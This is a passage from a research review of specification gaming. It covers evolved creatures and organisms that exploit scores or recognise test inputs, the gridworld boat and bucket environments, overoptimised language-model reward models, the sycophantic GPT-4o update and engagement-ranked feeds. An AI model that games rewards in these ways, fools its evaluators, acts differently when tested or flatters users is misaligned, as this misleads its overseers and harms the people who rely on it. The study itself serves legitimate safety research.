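Several anecdotes also describe what happened when someone tried to fix the objective, which makes them more informative than the boat race. Peter Krcah wanted to breed virtual creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the maximum height of its centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few heavy blocks on top of a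 long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

William Punch had a similar experience working with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy model allowed. They patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He first tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the inputs used in the test and to stop replicating there. When Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication,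 so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each line of descent.

Other exploits were easier to fix. GenProg, a program that evolves patches for faulty software, scores each patch by how many tests the software then passes. When it had to repair a sorting program and the test checked only that the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with correct answers in a text file, and one evolved program deleted the file, which gave it and all competing programs perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually fixed every such case by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

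Victoria Krakovna, first author of DeepMind's 2020 post, began a wider list in April 2018. It merged several existing collections, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, into a spreadsheet, and anyone could propose additions through a public form. Krakovna included only behaviour that was clearly a hack, leaving out results that were merely surprising or poor. The list started with 30 examples and had about 60 when the 2020 post appeared.

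Two copies made by other people show how the list grew. *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A later copy, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna puts the number at over 70 and calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, partly because human institutions also provide examples.

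The later copy labels most of its 69 entries by method. Evolutionary or genetic algorithms account for 26 and reinforcement learning for 24, while five entries involve learned reward models and seven involve language models. The newest entries fit the definition less consistently than the old ones. One is an image generator that was supposed to draw five tigers and instead produced a picture containing the words "five tigers", as clear a hack as the flipped block. Another is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to blackmail a user in 2023. The list gives its misspecified goal as producing the most likely next word. The threat may well be a bad result of that goal, but the entry doesn't show that making it scored highly on the goal, so it might not have met Krakovna's original standard.

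### A test with two scores

An anecdote usually gives the score that the system exploited and a person's judgement that something went wrong. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* replaced that judgement with a second score. Each of its small environments has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which the agent doesn't see and which measures how well it does what the designers want. The two functions differ in the environments that test for a faulty specification.

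Two of these concern reward hacking, which the paper calls reward gaming. One is a miniature CoastRunners in which a boat moves one cell at a time around a small track. The boat gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point per step. Performance is the boat's net clockwise progress. Instead of completing laps, the boat can step on and off one arrow tile, entering it 50 times in a 100-step episode for a total of 150 − 100 = 50 points. A boat that completes laps can earn as much, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer laps.

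In the other environment, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. At each step, any tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent stands on the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every tomato as watered. This is a working version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the kind of environment Amodei and colleagues had asked for a year earlier.

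The team trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to collect high reward while performing poorly, by going back and forth on the boat track and standing under the bucket. The team had expected this, since neither algorithm can detect that its reward is wrong.

One objection, which the paper itself raises, is that such a test is unfair because an agent cannot know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler system, or that stepping back and forth isn't a legitimate way to race. The paper answers that designers will face such situations in practice, because they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective even when they have written it down badly. It also points out that an agent has an incentive to overcome most other weaknesses but gains nothing by correcting a faulty reward function. For example, an agent that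 gets lost in an unfamiliar building earns less reward, so it benefits from learning to cope with change.

That is a sound reason to study the problem, but the results are limited because the team put the loopholes there. Two algorithms used them, which confirms that reward maximizers will exploit a loophole that is easy to find, but doesn't show how often ordinary tasks contain one. The paper notes that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, and that an agent tuned to pass these particular tests would not count as progress.

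Nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the same environments. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal. In a 50-step boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeated the old loop, stepping on and off a single tile even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, and its hidden score averaged 48.42, against 12.66 for GPT-5-mini.

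This is a strange case of reward hacking because GPT-5-mini, the model that looped, also did worse on the visible reward, averaging 9.43 points to Qwen3-235B-Thinking's 24.07. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the reward, which widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores. They attribute this to poor exploration. A model that is competent from the start soon finds a behavior that earns reward and sticks with it before trying the intended route. These models seem often to have stopped at the first behavior that worked, whereas the boat in the lagoon had found a better way to score than racing.

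Çağatan and Zhao also tested the old complaint about fairness by telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the missing description was not the main problem, because the model still trailed Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had received no description. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two, so ambiguity seems to explain much of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's failure. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well, apparently because it mistook the tile that interrupts the agent for an object to collect.

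### How much the collections can prove

The best evidence in the lists is that similar failures recur. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, and they grew tall and fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. In 2018 a reinforcement-learning agent that could alter its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. The cyclist of 1998 and the boat of 2016 both circled to collect bonuses. Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing software of the late 1990s created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, and in 2021 a simulated running robot exploited an overflow error to reach absurd speeds. These researchers used different algorithms, often decades apart, and made different mistakes in their code, but they all used a search procedure and a score that could be raised without achieving what they wanted. This supports the claim in "Concrete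 Problems in AI Safety" that such failures have general causes, and does so better than that paper's mostly hypothetical examples.

The lists can't support an estimate of how often systems exploit their objectives. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and Krakovna asked for hacks, so the lists leave out experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people. This is the informed opinion of many practitioners, but it doesn't show how common such gaps are across all experiments. The entries are also not independent. Three of the 69 come from Sims's creatures and three from one hobbyist's program for playing old Nintendo games. Rates came later, from experiments that gave many models the same opportunities, such as the eight settings, five of them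 unrelated to coding, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026).

The lists are also of little help in judging severity, because nearly all the older cases spoiled only an experiment or a game. Many entries cite research papers, but one in the earlier copy relies on a comment in an online forum, and another on a tweet about a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

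Krakovna has often heard the objection that each loophole was easy to close, and considers the length of the list the best reply. Fifty different loopholes suggest that designers won't foresee the next, even if each one looks obvious in hindsight. The anecdotes from digital evolution partly support both views. The researchers fixed GenProg, and Sims's creatures eventually learned to walk and swim once he had removed the exploits. But Krcah's first repair produced a new exploit, and so did Ofria's. Krcah noticed his only because he looked at the creatures themselves, as the numbers had looked like a great success. Patching seems to work when someone can watch the result and easily rerun the search. That was true of almost everything on the lists, but it is less true of a system already in use.

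A stronger objection from the sceptic is that many of the exploits depend on a simulator, since no real robot can slide along on phantom forces. Krakovna and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, not the bug itself. The designer reasons about a simplified picture of the world, but the agent also acts on the parts that the picture leaves out. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that its routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find one. Designers seldom write such assumptions down because the details never occur to them, and they will make more of them as tasks grow too complicated to think through.

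Krakovna and colleagues single out the assumption that the agent can't affect the specification itself. Wireheading violates this assumption, and so does an agent that changes what people want. For example, a traffic system could satisfy its users and get a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

The reply explains why a simulator bug might matter elsewhere, but the traffic system is hypothetical, and in 2020 the lists had little evidence from outside the laboratory to support it. They did include a few physical machines, such as the evolved radio and a line-following robot from 2004 that earned reward for staying on its path. The robot learned to reverse along a straight section, by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path around a curve. Stronger evidence came with language models. Rogero (2026),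 in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report, treats the boat and the sliding walker as early, simple examples of a behaviour that now appears in people's everyday sessions with coding agents.

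## Learned reward models: from fooled evaluators to overoptimized language models

Most people can recognize a good backflip, though few could write a formula for one. Researchers had been training agents on such judgements for several years before Krakovna and colleagues suggested doing so in 2020. The main obstacle is that an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to rate all of it would be too expensive. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a neural network called a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

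Learning a reward model from people's judgements puts two proxies between the designer and the agent. The judgements stand in for what the designer wants, and the reward model stands in for the judgements. An optimizer can fool the people, or it can find outputs that the reward model overrates. More data can improve an inaccurate reward model, but it won't help if people approve of the wrong thing.

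### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work with modern neural networks. The system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, an agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network predicts. The second shows a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third keeps refitting the network to all the comparisons collected so far, so the reward changes while the agent is learning.

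Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. But a comparison contains no number, so the training needs a rule that connects the network's scores to people's choices. The rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player will beat the other. If r(A) is the network's total score for clip A, then

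P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. For a language model, with a request x and two answers y, the quantity to minimize is

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) ) ],

where E stands for the average over all comparisons. Suppose the network scores one answer at 1.5 and another at 0.5. It thereby predicts that a person will choose the first with probability σ(1), or about 73 per cent. If the person does so, the comparison contributes 0.31 to the loss. If the person chooses the other answer, it contributes 1.31, and training lowers the first score and raises the second. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit equally well because only the difference counts, so developers usually shift the scores to a fixed average.

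The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing.

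### The robot hand and the frozen reward models

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The reward model correctly predicted that people would approve of these clips, but they were judging from a flat image, which doesn't reliably show whether a hand is holding anything. More comparisons of the same kind of image would only have trained the reward model to reproduce their mistake more precisely. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

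In the video game Pong, the failure came from the reward network itself. Christiano and colleagues tested gathering all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program with access to the true score to make them. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons covered only a beginner's play, so as the agent changed, it reached unfamiliar situations where the network's predictions captured only part of the true reward.

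Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied this failure more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. A program made most of the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true score. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

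The new agent, trained with a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score plummeted. Human error can't explain this, because the comparisons came from a program. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the reward models followed the true score less closely over short intervals than over long ones. An agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late, perhaps by repeating the moments around a scoring event without completing it.

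Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. When the reward model keeps learning, an exploit shows up in new clips as soon as it becomes common, the annotator marks it as bad, and the updated model scores it lower. Even then, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

This result is relevant to reward pretraining, the 2016 proposal to freeze the reward function before the agent starts learning. In these three games, freezing the reward model removed the corrections that had kept it accurate.

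Continued feedback was less useful when the annotators wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators marked clips down when the character died, which the game doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. These annotators had no experience of reinforcement learning and were trying to be helpful. More feedback from them would probably have reinforced the same behaviour.

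### Language models and the KL penalty

A language model can serve as the policy in the same scheme. It receives a request or the start of a text, its actions are the words it writes, and the reward model scores the finished text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this method on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They asked people to pick the best of four texts, so their loss function compares four scores instead of the two that Christiano and colleagues used.

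They did not train the policy on the reward model's score alone. The full reward for a text y written in response to x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the trained model's KL divergence from the original. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and grows as the trained model favours texts the original would rarely produce.

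The penalty keeps the language model's outputs varied and similar to the reward model's training text. In some experiments it also formed part of the task, because Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In a test without the penalty, the reward came from a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had learned from real reviews, which presumably did not train it to give low scores to jumbles of pleasant words.

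An accident during the project showed that the penalty could keep text fluent, but that the content of the text depended on the reward. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest, still in natural language. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

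### Summarizers that learned to copy

With the signs correct, the method worked well for style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Summaries were harder, and Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels each for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, continuing to collect them as the model improved. Labellers from the data company Scale AI preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news.

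Ziegler and colleagues found these numbers worrying. They found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. It chose its sentences with some care, skipping greetings and other preamble. But the labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the model 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

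Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article usually remains true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and judged 26 of them accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions also told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and said nothing against copying. This explains why the model copied, but not why labellers strongly preferred its summaries to those written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked accuracy by looking for copied text, which is much faster than reading everything closely.

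If so, the summarizer failed in the same way as the robot hand. The reward model had correctly learned what the labellers rewarded, but the labellers were using a shortcut. Collecting labels throughout training had prevented lasting reward hacking in the Atari games. Here it made quality control harder because the labels had to arrive quickly, and the researchers did not notice the problem in time. Summaries are also hard to judge. Even the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

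### Training past the peak

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first tried to improve the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

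The summaries improved a great deal. In 61 per cent of cases, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time.

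Even with good labels, the reward model was not safe to optimize without limit. To test the limit, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the model, each with a different β. A larger β kept a policy closer to the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit users' own. The researchers plotted how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries, and how often the reward model predicted they would, against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model.

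At first, more optimization against the reward model gave better summaries. With further optimization, people's actual preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

The paper includes examples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. A Reddit user had written a short summary about being 28 and wanting to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a colleague follow nearly the same pattern. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, usually despite a reasonable compromise, with results that are "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a misspelled plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries are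 long, low-quality and full of oddities but still convey the rough gist of each post.

Some of these oddities resemble biases that the researchers measured in their later reward models. In a test on posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end about two times in three. The larger one was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. Each bias is small among ordinary summaries and might tip a close decision, but a policy trained hard enough can push every summary in that direction.

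Summaries could be optimized considerably further against a reward model learned from people's judgements than against a hand-written measure before their quality began to fall. The hand-written measure was ROUGE, a standard score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE to choose, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the learned reward model.

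### A formula for overoptimization

Plotting such a curve in detail takes many human judgements, because neighbouring points differ only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize a language model against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

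They used two kinds of optimization. One was the reinforcement learning of the earlier studies, with the KL penalty normally switched off. The other, best-of-n sampling, does no further training of the language model. It generates n answers to each request and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Its KL divergence from the original model follows directly from n:

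KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the original model's score set to zero, it follows

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how much the true objective gains at first, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues also called β.) Gao and colleagues estimated the two numbers separately for each method and each proxy.

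An illustration for best-of-n sampling, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, shows the shape of the curve.

| Answers per request (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. Going from 100 answers to 1,400 takes 14 times as much computing and adds only 0.07 to the gold score. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It then declines slowly, and at about 200 billion answers it would be back at zero, no better than taking the first answer. The proxy score rises throughout, because the method always keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, so a developer who could see only the proxy could not tell that the gold score had peaked.

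Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results well. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They also suggest why the gold score starts to fall. If longer answers are always better among the examples used to train a reward model, it may learn that length is good without limit. A policy that keeps adding words will eventually reach lengths at which this is false. In other experiments, OpenAI had seen optimized models give very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

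### What makes the peak come later

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that more complex agents would find more ways to hack their rewards, and Krakovna and colleagues expected the same of better algorithms. In this experiment, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. But both reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because it involves only two sizes of one kind of model. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were not powerful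 enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that are.

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The strength of the penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training algorithm's settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can keep a policy from moving past its peak gold score but can't raise that peak, and the developer still has to find where it is.

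KL divergence also proved a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain. By the formula above, best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10¹⁰⁹ answers per request to reach the KL divergence of 250 at which Stiennon and colleagues' policy produced its summary about gymnastics. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges, who rated the two methods about equally at the same level of predicted reward.

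The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k stages together give

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new reward models therefore add βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, a single reward model gives a gold score of 3.39, and four in succession (k = 4) give 4.78. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and it must break down when the stages become very short. But it agrees with the results in Pong and the other Atari games, where reward models that kept learning were much harder to exploit.

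The study's main limitation is that it uses a gold reward model in place of people. The gold and proxy models belong to the same family and may make similar mistakes, so a proxy could match the gold model better than it would match a person. More importantly, the gold model's scores count as correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures how a policy exploits the difference between a reward model and its labels, but it can't detect wrong labels, like those for the robot hand and probably the copied summaries. Gao and colleagues describe this as the study's main weakness.

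### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without using reinforcement learning or fitting a separate reward model. This seemed to remove the component that policies had been exploiting. The method is simpler and more stable than the older procedure, and in its first tests it did as well or better.

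Direct alignment algorithms did not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the outputs of models trained with these methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a simple curve based on the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve based on the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length, the most obvious bias, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

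This makes it unlikely that the separate network was the underlying cause of the problem. A limited set of comparisons leaves many of people's preferences unspecified, and training has to fill those gaps, whether in a reward model or in the language model itself.

Developers still cannot reliably calculate how much optimization a given set of comparisons will support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. It describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. Such a law would help developers decide how many comparisons to buy.

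### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Research on overoptimization usually treats the human judgement, or some substitute for it, as correct, but in sycophancy the judgement itself fails. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, possibly by "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving them. A chatbot can do this with flattery and agreement, much as the robot hand did with a camera angle.

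On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's sycophancy went beyond flattery to validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. The company considered this a possible safety risk, because it could harm users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

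A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces the explanation in that first statement. OpenAI uses feedback from users in training, including their clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. In this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model had drifted towards answers that were overly supportive but insincere.

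This was a routine update that went wrong. GPT-4o had already had five major updates in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company was in the best position to know, but the update was not an experiment, and a diagnosis after the fact can't show how much of the change came from user feedback and how much from other parts of the training.

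If the diagnosis is right, the usual ways of delaying overoptimization would have had limited value. Larger reward models and more comparisons moved the peak further out in Gao and colleagues' experiments because they brought the proxy closer to the labels. But a thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice or seen the results, so a model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still give a high reward to flattery that people enjoy. To correct that, a developer needs other evidence about what is good for users, such as their opinion of the advice a month later, which takes longer to collect and is harder to attribute to a single answer.

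## Recommender systems: engagement as a proxy for what users value

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows each person. They learn mostly from engagement, meaning what people click, how long they watch, and what they share or reply to. People can use the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT to give an opinion, but few people click on something to tell a company what is good for them. Companies were nevertheless ranking content by clicks years before anyone trained a chatbot on human ratings.

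### How a feed is ranked

A social network first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. For each post, machine-learning models estimate how likely this user is to respond in various ways. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its scoring formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X, formerly Twitter, released new ranking code in January 2026. A model based on the language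 model Grok now makes the predictions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The same user has a 5 per cent chance of liking an insulting political post and a 4 per cent chance of replying, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The post ranks first because the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. If a reply had a weight of 4, the photo would rank first, with 0.24 to the post's 0.21.

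Users' responses then become new training data, which creates the same kind of feedback loop as in the 2016 agenda's example of ads shown in large type. Several optimizers work on the same score. The training algorithm improves the predictions, engineers adjust the system to raise a target metric, and publishers learn which posts reach the most people.

### What engagement omits, exploits and changes

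Engagement can fail as a proxy in at least three ways, which call for different evidence. One is that it may omit something that matters. Watch time, for example, counts an hour spent learning to repair a bicycle the same as an hour the viewer would rather have spent asleep. The omission may do little harm while optimization is weak, but a theorem shows how strong optimization can drive down whatever an objective leaves out.

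Ranking by engagement may also promote material that exploits habit or outrage. When people stop scrolling to read an insult or argue with it, the system counts this as engagement and shows them more like it. To detect this, researchers have to compare what people engage with to what they say they want.

Finally, the system may change what its users want. Someone who sees enough posts about one subject may come to care about it more, and a person with narrow interests is easier to predict. Asking users what they want can't settle whether this has happened, because the feed may have influenced their answers too.

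### From clicks to surveys

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) argues that designers of recommender systems could learn from research on AI alignment. It describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognized examples of a misaligned recommender. Systems that ranked items by expected clicks favoured attention-grabbing titles, regardless of the content's quality. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook therefore began to use dwell time, the time someone stays on a page before returning to the list. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it.

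Most large systems later added classifiers trained on examples people had labelled as clickbait. These worked better than hand-designed measures alone, much as learned reward models worked better than word-overlap scores for choosing summaries. But Stray, Vendrov and colleagues object that companies usually act only once a problem is widespread, and that fixing one problem can cause another that is harder to measure. A company that optimizes for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers are also most likely to notice the problems that affect themselves and their friends.

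YouTube replaced view counts with watch time as its metric. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs the change from published interviews and company statements. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, urged colleagues to maximize watch time, arguing that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube set a target of a billion hours a day. In 2016 its engineers found around 150 small improvements, some of which increased watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent. If each had added exactly 0.2 per cent, the combined increase would have been about 35 per cent.

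The company later moved away from Goodrow's definition. YouTube began using satisfaction surveys in 2015, and Google acknowledged in 2019 that people who watch for longer are not necessarily having a positive experience. By then YouTube's engineers divided the recommender's objectives into engagement (such as clicks) and satisfaction (such as likes and ratings).

Facebook tried to choose a measure more closely tied to well-being. In December 2017 two of its researchers cited published studies to argue that passive scrolling may make people feel worse, while interacting with people they care about can be beneficial. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave product teams the new goal of increasing "meaningful social interactions". Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found meaningful. It also began to rank posts higher in the News Feed if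 it predicted that users would want to discuss them with friends.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change used predictions as a proxy for meaningful interactions, and those interactions as a proxy for well-being, even though a long conversation below a post may be a quarrel. Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in an email that the company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling to reach an audience, and he blamed Facebook's change, according to internal documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal (2021). BuzzFeed had built its business on content that spreads on social media, so it had an interest in complaining about any change that reduced its reach.

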